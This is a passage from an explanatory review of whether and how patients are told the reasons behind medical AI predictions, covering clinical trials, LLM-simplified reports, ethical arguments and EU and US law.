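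That would have been worth asking, because the report's terms are easy to misread. In the report, "risk" means the chance that the knee will be the same or worse after surgery, and "benefit" means the chance that it will be better. If the benefit is 75%, the risk is 25%. A patient could easily mistake that 25% for the chance of a dangerous complication, which the report gives separately.

The prediction is also limited to how the knee will do after surgery, because everyone in the training data had the operation. A patient who reads "75% chance of improvement" therefore isn't given the chance of improving without surgery. Patients in the education-only group of the 2025 trial improved by about 10 points on average, though 85% of them didn't have surgery. Jayakumar and colleagues hope that later models will also predict the results of physiotherapy and other treatments.

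In the 2025 trial, the aid group's knee scores rose by about 32 points in six to nine months, three times as much as the other group's. Extra surgery can't account for this. Ten more people in the aid group had the operation, but even if it had added 50 points to each of their scores, the group's average would have risen by only 5. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to keep to their treatment. Perhaps it did, but it is hard to believe that a few minutes with a report could help arthritis this much. Patients rated their own knees and knew which group they were in, which may have inflated the difference. The first trial, in the same clinic, found a gain of only 5 points.

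The aid group also felt less regret after six to nine months, but this may not be a separate benefit, because people whose knees feel better have less to regret.

Bansback and colleagues also tested personal predictions for knee surgery, but with less success. In their first trial, an online aid with a report for the surgeon improved decisions mainly by increasing patients' knowledge, according to Jayakumar and colleagues. Their second trial used the same tools and found no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction, quality of life or whether surgery met patients' expectations.

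### Predicting what a man will choose

The PSA blood test can find prostate cancer early, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Whether to have it depends partly on how a man feels about those possibilities. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, tried to help men at a Taiwanese hospital decide by predicting what each man would choose.

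Researchers asked 507 men about their symptoms, background and concerns, and trained a model to predict which of them would accept the test. Then 367 other men watched a video, talked to a member of staff and answered the same questions. Half of these men also saw a message beginning "Your most likely choice is", which predicted either that they would accept the test or that they would reconsider or refuse it. The staff described this as a second opinion based on the choices of similar patients.

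Men who saw the message felt less conflicted about the decision (31.6 against 35.4, on a scale that runs to 64) and a good deal more satisfied with it. Total anxiety scores were about the same in both groups. The message predicted what the man would choose and contained no information about his prostate, whereas a second opinion normally gives another doctor's view of what would be best for the patient. It's not surprising that people feel surer of a choice when a computer has predicted they will make it.

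| | Accepted the test | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Told they would probably accept (67 men) | 34 | 33 |
| Told they would probably not (118 men) | 21 | 97 |
| Saw no message (182 men) | 44 | 138 |

In Lin and colleagues' trial, 30% of the men who saw a message accepted, compared with 24% of those who saw none, a difference that could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the message strongly influenced men's choices, because 51% of those told they would accept did so, compared with the same 24%. But the model picked out men whose answers resembled those of earlier men who had accepted, so more of them should have accepted even without the message. Comparing the whole groups is fairer because it avoids this selection. The researchers could have measured influence by also running the model on the men who saw no message, without showing them the results.

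The model also wasn't very good at predicting the men's choices. Its prediction matched the final choice of 131 of the 185 men, while telling every man that he would probably not have the test would have matched 130. The model had looked excellent in the development data, with a c statistic of 0.93.

The men saw no reasons for the prediction. Lin and colleagues propose adding SHAP values in a later version, to show each man which of his answers made him resemble men who accepted the test. That might help him notice what he cares about, but he could also mistake it for a medical reason to have the test.

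### A prediction that stopped at the doctor

Some developers expect clinicians to pass explanations on to patients, and a trial at the Charité hospital in Berlin shows how that can fail. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, the doctor could open a graph of the predicted risk that the kidney would fail within a year, with the five factors that mattered most. The doctors were trained to use the model and could choose to show patients the graph.

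The researchers hoped this would prompt doctors to discuss what would happen if the kidney failed, such as dialysis or another transplant. Over 12 months, 14 of the 36 patients in the AI group (39%) remembered such a conversation, as did 16 of the 40 others (40%). The groups also did not differ in patients' involvement in decisions or their distress.

The model performed well, with a c statistic of 0.92 among these patients. But only one doctor reported using it at every visit, and the others used it at 30% of visits or fewer. They said they were short of time, the score didn't immediately affect treatment, and it was in a separate tab. The trial was also smaller than planned, and doctors were already having these conversations far more often than the researchers had expected. It therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from a tool that doctors use regularly. It also provides very little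 evidence about whether the five factors would have made sense to patients, since few patients can have seen them.

### Rewriting reports and notes in plain language

Language models can also explain text that a doctor has already written. These explanations are easier to test than explanations of predictions, because researchers can compare them with the original.

Radiology reports have received the most attention, since many patients can now read them online. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled 38 studies in which lay people or clinicians judged AI-simplified reports. Lay people and patients rated how well they felt they understood the reports at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified versions and 2.16 for the originals. Only eight of the studies recruited patients who were having scans, and only two randomly assigned patients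 to one version or the other.

AI-simplified reports improved tested comprehension only slightly in one large experiment. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 803 online volunteers either a real brain scan report or ChatGPT's plain-language version of it. Volunteers averaged 5.61 out of 7 on a quiz with the original and 5.78 with the simplified version, a gain of about 2 percentage points. Ordinary decision aids raise knowledge scores by about 12 points.

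The simplified report had limited room to improve scores in this comparison because most of the volunteers had degrees and they already scored 80% on the original. Patients who find reading difficult might gain more. Simplified reports may earn such high ratings despite raising scores so little because a person can score 80% on a report and still find it unpleasant to read.

The simplified report made no difference to volunteers' anxiety. Those who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, but this doesn't show that understanding causes worry. Volunteers were paid 25 cents to read a stranger's report, and those who only skimmed it probably neither learned much nor worried much. Patients reading about a shadow in their own brain may react differently.

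Simplified reports also contain mistakes. Alabed and colleagues estimated that 7.2% of them contain errors and 0.9% contain clinically significant errors, though the second figure comes from only two studies. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* also lists the risk that a simpler version may not convey how uncertain the diagnosis is.

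The app Patiently AI rewrites medical notes for a chosen reader, such as a child or a carer, in a chosen tone. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) showed 54 online volunteers five notes, each beside the app's version. The volunteers answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly and preferred the app's version in 70% of cases.

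The app's contribution to the 98.1% is unknown because nobody answered the questions with only the original notes. Participants had both versions and could have taken the answers from either. The questions were about facts such as the name of a new medicine or the date of the next appointment, which a reader can find without understanding the illness. GPT-4o, the language model the app uses, invented the notes, and Lamb edited them where necessary. Real notes full of abbreviations and half-finished sentences would probably be harder for both the app and the reader.

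Lamb also asked 15 health professionals to check ten of the app's explanations. They judged the explanations safe in 87.3% of 150 assessments, but nine of the ten drew at least one objection. Reviewers worried most often that the simple wording played down a serious problem. They also objected to general advice that wasn't in the original note. The most objections, from five of the 15 reviewers, were to a reassuring explanation for the carer of someone who kept falling because of low blood pressure on standing. A patient or carer who chooses the reassuring tone may be the person who most needs to hear that something is serious.

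### Numbers that disappear

A language model can also change how large a risk seems by leaving out the numbers. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews gave ChatGPT a patient leaflet, a scientific paper or both, and asked it to explain the risks of six procedures, including chemotherapy and a liver biopsy, to an average patient.

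When ChatGPT had only the paper, it left out every percentage. The chemotherapy paper reported that 90% of patients had fatigue and 95% had weakness, but ChatGPT wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak". Someone could reasonably take "may" to mean a one-in-four chance. When ChatGPT had both the paper and the leaflet, with the same instructions, it used nothing from the paper that wasn't already in the leaflet. When the prompt named both files and allowed it to add useful details from the paper, its text included 94% of the details the researchers were looking for. GPT-5 gave consistent results.

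A doctor who uploads a recent study should therefore check the summary, which may not reflect it. Including more of the paper doesn't always help the patient, though. The chemotherapy paper was partly about fasting during treatment, and the researchers counted it as a success if ChatGPT mentioned fasting as a way to reduce side effects. Most oncologists would want to discuss fasting with a patient before it appeared in a leaflet. No patients read the summaries, so the experiment can't show which version they would have understood better.

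Patients may prefer to put their questions to a chatbot. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* describes 131 adults who tried an assistant that explained test results. They gave it 81 out of 100 for ease of use, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. The study had no comparison group and did not test what participants had learned. Ease-of-use ratings don't make up for these gaps, since Ahamed and colleagues cite a study in which people who used language models for medical decisions did no better than people who used Google. Unlike a simplified report, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot gives answers that depend partly on what the person thinks to ask and which symptoms they mention.

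### Why these trials don't test explanations of a model's reasoning

The studies differ in who took part, in what the researchers tested, and in whether anyone could see the effect of an AI's mistakes.

| Material | Who received it | Was understanding tested? | What happened when the AI was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee surgery predictions (two trials) | Patients making the decision | No | Unknown, as the trials didn't compare predictions with results |
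| Predicted choice about PSA testing | Men making the decision | Only before they saw the prediction | 54 of 185 men chose differently |
| Risk of kidney failure | Patients' doctors | No | Unknown, as few doctors used it |
| Simplified brain scan report | Online volunteers | Yes | Not studied |
| App for medical notes | Online volunteers | Yes, but with no comparison | Experts raised concerns, but volunteers' reactions to errors weren't studied |

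These trials did not test whether real patients understood the AI's output, and the people who were tested read about somebody else. This is partly because patients in a clinic are anxious and short of time, and researchers are reluctant to add a quiz. But the knee trials already included several questionnaires on conflict, regret and satisfaction, so a question about the patient's own prediction would have added little burden.

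None of the trials compared giving patients a prediction and the reasons for it with giving them the prediction alone. The knee report did include something like an explanation, because it showed how the expected result varied with factors that a patient could change. But patients in the aid group also answered questions about their preferences and went through the report with a surgeon, and any of these could have produced the higher scores. A third group that received the prediction and the conversation, but no information about the factors, would have helped to separate these effects.

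The rewriting studies can't fill this gap, because translating a report differs from explaining a prediction. A radiologist's report already contains the reasoning of someone who looked at the scan, and a good plain-language version preserves it. A risk of 32% comes with no written reasoning. A language model asked to explain it could put SHAP scores into sentences, which would keep all the problems with those scores, or it could write medical reasons of its own, as GPT-4V did in the skin cancer study.

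A trial that did test explanations might have to be large. If explanations improved comprehension only as much as simpler language did in the brain scan experiment, about an eighth of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The larger knee trial had about 100. An explanation that mattered to patients ought to have a bigger effect, which a trial of a few hundred people would be enough to detect.

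## What ethicists and laws say patients should be told

Trials haven't yet settled whether patients need the reasons for a prediction, but ethicists have argued about it on other grounds, and lawmakers have already answered parts of the question. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a typical case in which an AI finds a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of being malignant. The radiologist receives this figure and a heat map. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises she can't explain.

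Some ethicists think the patient mainly needs to know how far to trust the AI's 87% prediction. Others think the patient is owed the reasons behind it, or that the radiologist needs those reasons and should explain them to the patient in plain language.

### A tested prediction and its limits

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. They use these drugs because evidence shows that the drugs help. By the same reasoning, the patient with the nodule doesn't need to know how the model works. It would be more useful to know how many nodules with this score turned out to be cancer, whose scans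 the developers tested the model on, and what a biopsy would add.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that decisions about a single patient should rely on thorough testing of the model rather than on explanations. A heat map marks part of a scan without showing what about it mattered, so viewers have to guess, and they tend to guess whatever they would have looked for themselves. The researchers still think explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

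The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) shares their distrust of explanations that another method produces after the fact. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* argues that such an explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read, which she finds are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. Ankolekar worries more that demands for transparency will push developers towards less accurate models. Both may be right, since Rudin's claim is strongest for patient records and Ankolekar's example is a scan. But a readable model doesn't by itself answer a patient's questions, as the heart-disease tree showed.

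London's comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a prediction depends on what the doctor types into a computer and the way aspirin works does not. If Joyce's record wrongly listed her as a non-smoker, QCancer would give her a risk of 14.2% instead of 31.9%, and testing it on other people would not reveal the mistake. Joyce could spot it if she saw the inputs. So even people who think patients need only a reliable number should want patients to see the inputs.

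Accuracy tests are also weaker evidence than drug trials, which measure whether patients get better. The kidney model in Berlin ranked patients very well but had no detectable effect on their care.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a compromise where each explanation comes with a short statement of its limits, written for professionals and lay people. Joyce's card might warn her that the scores don't add up to her risk and don't show what causes cancer. That would correct two likely mistakes, although a reader who finds the scores hard to understand may stop reading before the card.

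### Reasons a patient can follow

The case for giving patients reasons for an AI's prediction usually starts from consent. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that an AI's analysis of someone's data is a medical act, so the person has a right to know about it, refuse it or ask for a human review. Brown and Yamoah are mainly concerned about AI that works without a doctor. Some tuberculosis screening programmes in Tanzania and elsewhere use software called CAD4TB to read chest X-rays where no trained person is available. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells the patients that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. Someone with tuberculosis whom the software misses may go home untreated and infect others.

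Brown and Yamoah draw on published studies and guides to using the software, and note that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about it. A right to human review is also hard to honour in clinics that use the software because they have no radiologist. These clinics might be able to send disputed scans elsewhere, but a patient who refuses the AI may go without a test.

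Even the error rate is hard to explain to patients. An early study in Tanzania found that CAD4TB, software that detects tuberculosis, had a c statistic of 0.84. This measures how well the software ranks people by how likely they are to have the disease, but a patient could easily hear "84%" as the chance that their own result is right. It would be better to tell patients how many people with tuberculosis the software misses at the cut-off their clinic uses.

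Patients may also need an explanation so that they can contest a decision. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm list what a patient would need to know: which data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the health professionals. Little of this concerns how the model combined its inputs. Someone who cares only about whether a prediction is reliable would also want to disclose most of it, so the two positions are closer than they first seem.

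They differ more when the patient and the hospital disagree. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that whoever produces the explanation has many methods and settings to choose from, and can pick one that suits their side. This could easily be done with Joyce's explanation. Her age scores 28.7 points because she is compared with a woman of 40. If she were compared with a woman of 65, her age would score nothing, though the prediction would be the same. A patient who suspected that the model had marked her down for her age could therefore receive a correct chart that gave age no weight.

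Giving reasons can also make patients less likely to object to a prediction. In the skin experiment, written reasons made lay people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. An explanation meant to let people challenge a prediction should include something they can check, such as the inputs or evidence against the prediction.

### A clinician who understands the model and translates it

One view is that AI predictions should be handled like X-rays, with the explanation of the model meant for the doctor. A doctor reads an X-ray, combines it with everything else she knows about the patient and explains the result. Few people think it violates patients' rights that they don't read their own X-rays.

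There is also a legal argument for explanations. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare an AI "Oracle", which gives answers without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which can explain itself. They argue that explanations help to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong, and reduce the risk of defensive medicine, where doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. If a doctor overrides an Oracle that was right, she looks reckless, and if she follows one that was wrong, she can't show that she used her judgement. She can protect herself by ordering another scan, but the patient then has to have it. Explanations would help only if doctors can tell good ones from bad.

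Doctors also need skills that many of them lack. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) says clinicians should understand calibration and confidence intervals, check sellers' claims against independent studies, and notice when a model is being used on patients unlike those in its training data. She finds that hospitals seldom require or test these skills. She also warns that good laws aren't enough. Biobanks (collections of samples and health data for research) ended up with different consent practices under identical European data protection rules because the people applying the rules understood them differently. She suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that poor understanding also contributed to well-known AI failures.

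Relying on doctors to explain predictions to patients also fails when the doctor doesn't look at the prediction or isn't there. Most doctors in the Berlin trial rarely opened the kidney prediction, and people who use OPIS or a skin app at home have no doctor with them.

### Judging an explanation by its use

These positions conflict less if explanations serve different purposes. In *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), the philosophers Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson treat explaining as an act of communication. An explanation is good if it lets a particular audience draw the conclusions they need for a particular purpose. A heat map may help a developer who wants to know whether the model will fail on scans from another hospital, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to have a biopsy. A patient who thinks the hospital made a mistake needs yet another kind of explanation.

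Someone still has to choose the purpose of an explanation. If a hospital decides that patients need one only to sign a consent form, a poor explanation may be enough. Nyrup and Robinson's account does bring such disagreements into the open, which they see as a strength, but it can't settle them. Patients in the interviews wanted to see every factor behind a score, and an explanation judged only by its practical use might leave some out.

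Ankolekar turns a similar idea into a test. Instead of asking whether the hospital provided an explanation, we should ask whether the patient can use it. A useful explanation would cover:

- what the AI recommends, and for which decision
- how confident it is, and what that means in practice
- its main limitations, such as poor performance in certain groups
- the alternatives.

After the appointment, staff would check whether patients could answer questions about these things. Ankolekar also suggests that developers involve patients from the start and test their comprehension.

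This is a better standard than a signature, and researchers could apply it easily. It is probably better as a test of the explanation than of each patient. If most people who read a leaflet can't say what the 87% means, the developer should rewrite it. A doctor should explain the number again to a frightened patient who doesn't understand it, but delaying treatment until they do would be cruel.

Ankolekar's list also leaves out the question the patient asked, which was why the computer thinks it's cancer. Perhaps the patient really wanted to know whether the computer could be wrong, which the list covers. If not, the honest reply may be that nobody can fully say why, that the nodule looks like cancers in the training scans, and that a biopsy would settle the matter better than any explanation of the model.

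### The EU AI Act: information for hospitals

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes the provider of an AI system, who develops or sells it, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. A hospital is therefore a deployer, but a patient using an app at home is not. The strictest rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which carries the amended text, the instructions for a high-risk system must include its intended purpose, its accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system works for specific groups. Information that helps explain the output is required only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't oblige anyone to supply SHAP scores.

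Patients asked about much of this when they wrote to OPIS. But Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand, and it doesn't require the hospital to pass them on to patients.

An older law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, gives patients some protection by requiring manufacturers of devices meant for lay people to provide instructions that those users can easily understand and apply. The requirement covers how to use the device, so a manufacturer could meet it without giving any reasons for a prediction.

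### The right to an explanation, and why most medical AI falls outside it

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on an AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

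The right to an explanation covers the whole decision, and the model's calculations are only part of that. A hospital might satisfy this right by telling a patient, "The software put you in the second most urgent group because of your pulse and temperature, and a nurse agreed after examining you."

The right also applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with one group excepted. Annex III lists uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most medical AI is instead high-risk under Annex I, because it is a medical device that needs approval from an independent assessor. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who says the threshold is roughly Class IIa devices and above. His examples include software that analyses scans to diagnose disease.

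Ankolekar writes that deployers of high-risk AI must explain decisions to the people they affect, and that much medical AI will be high-risk because it is medical device software. But Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so being high-risk as medical device software gives most patients no such right under the Act. Software that reads lung scans would almost certainly be a medical device, so the patient in Ankolekar's example probably couldn't use Article 86. This doesn't weaken the argument that explanations should be usable, but patients have less legal support than the article suggests. Doctors still have ordinary duties under national law to inform patients about their diagnosis and options.

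The health uses that fall under Annex III include, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, software that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically, software that decides who is eligible for preventive screening, and an insurer's risk assessments. Annex III does not cover software that only identifies people in need of preventive care, without affecting their access to it.

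Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 would add a less obvious group. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) describes an AI that analyses how patients walk and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. The draft counts this as biometric categorisation, which is listed in Annex III. By the same reasoning, a model like the one in Trondheim, which estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from an infant's movements, might also count. A patient could then have a right to an explanation when an AI infers her illness from her walk but not when it finds a tumour on her scan, a difference that is hard to justify ethically. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version may change.

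Emergency triage software that also makes clinical assessments is a harder case, because it may be a medical device as well. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both sets of rules. If so, patients should keep their Article 86 right, because the software is still on the Annex III list.

### Which dates apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, so the timetable in Ankolekar's March article is out of date. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu lists the amended dates.

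| Rule | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50: people must know when they are dealing with an AI, such as a chatbot | The public, including patients | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86: explanation of a decision | People affected by an Annex III system | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Article 13, for Annex III systems | Hospitals and other deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for medical devices | Hospitals and other deployers | 2 August 2028 |

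The EU did not postpone Article 86, so it formally applies already. But the rules that define an Annex III system as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so until then the right covers few or no systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise dates its practical effect from December 2027.

Article 13 may not apply to every device even in 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lets a company keep selling a high-risk model without new obligations if it was lawfully on the market before the deadline and its design doesn't change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan reader in 2030 that never had to meet the new rules. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit requirements, possibly including Article 13, because device law already gives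 equal protection. A December 2025 proposal would regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law.

### Data protection law and the refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients rights that don't depend on the AI Act's lists. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest it. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, at least for these automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. The phrase "right to an explanation" reflects Recital 71, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation, rather than either article.

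In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 what Article 15 requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

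The court also suggested that an adequate explanation might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Occlusion-1 does almost exactly this. An explanation such as "With no difficulty swallowing, your figure would have been 1.1%" is short, easy to understand and true to the model.

This kind of explanation works well for a phone contract because the customer can correct a wrong income or see what would have to change. A patient may take the same kind of explanation as a reason to treat the symptom, so an explanation that meets the court's standard could still mislead patients.

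Reasons like those the language model GPT-4V wrote in the skin experiment don't describe the procedure that produced the verdict, so it is hard to see how they could meet the court's requirement to explain what was "actually applied".

The main obstacle for patients is that the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A doctor nearly always takes the final decision, so, as Ankolekar points out, the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. An earlier ruling, from December 2023 (C-634/21), makes this less clear-cut. The court held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If that reasoning extends to medicine, patients would have the best claim when their doctor follows the AI. But they would have to know that the doctor did, and the doctor may not realise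 it. The GPs in the QCancer experiment rarely reversed a decision, so it isn't clear that they would meet the "draws strongly" test.

Whether or not any of this applies, Article 15 gives anyone the right to ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. This should include the inputs to a prediction and the prediction itself, since both are data about the patient. Someone in Joyce's position in the EU could therefore find out that a hospital had recorded her as a non-smoker, even if the hospital never had to tell her how the model worked.

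### The United States: reasons for professionals

American law gives software companies a motive to explain their products to doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
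3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The third and fourth conditions mention only health professionals, so software that gives recommendations to patients can't use this exemption, however well it explains its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, has taken the same view, although it chooses not to enforce device rules for many low-risk apps.

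There is a sensible reason for the difference, since most patients have little to check a recommendation against. But the exemption assumes that doctors can judge a recommendation if they can see the basis for it, and clinicians' trouble with SHAP charts and conditional probabilities suggests that many can't. A company could formally meet the condition with an explanation that few doctors would use.

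Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a set of options didn't qualify for exemption from device rules. Under the January 2026 revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce those rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes the doctor's ability to review the reasons for a recommendation more important, because there may be no alternatives to compare it with. The revision doesn't give patients any right to those reasons.

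Federal rules on electronic health records also favour clinicians. Since January 2025, a rule that the health department finalised in December 2023 has required certified record systems to give users details of the predictive models supplied with them, including the intended patients, known inappropriate uses, which people the developers left out of the training data, and how well the model performed in testing. Article 13 of the AI Act will later require similar disclosures in Europe. In December 2025, however, the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software companies. Without them, a doctor whose patient asked whether a model had been tested on similar people would have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

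Some states require disclosure to patients, though mostly just that AI was involved. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. It also wouldn't cover a risk score from an ordinary prediction model, since that isn't generative AI. A broader Texas rule, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

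A patient in Texas with a lung nodule would therefore learn that an AI helped read the scan. The law doesn't require the doctor to say how often the AI is wrong, whether it works for people with the patient's condition, or what the 87% means.
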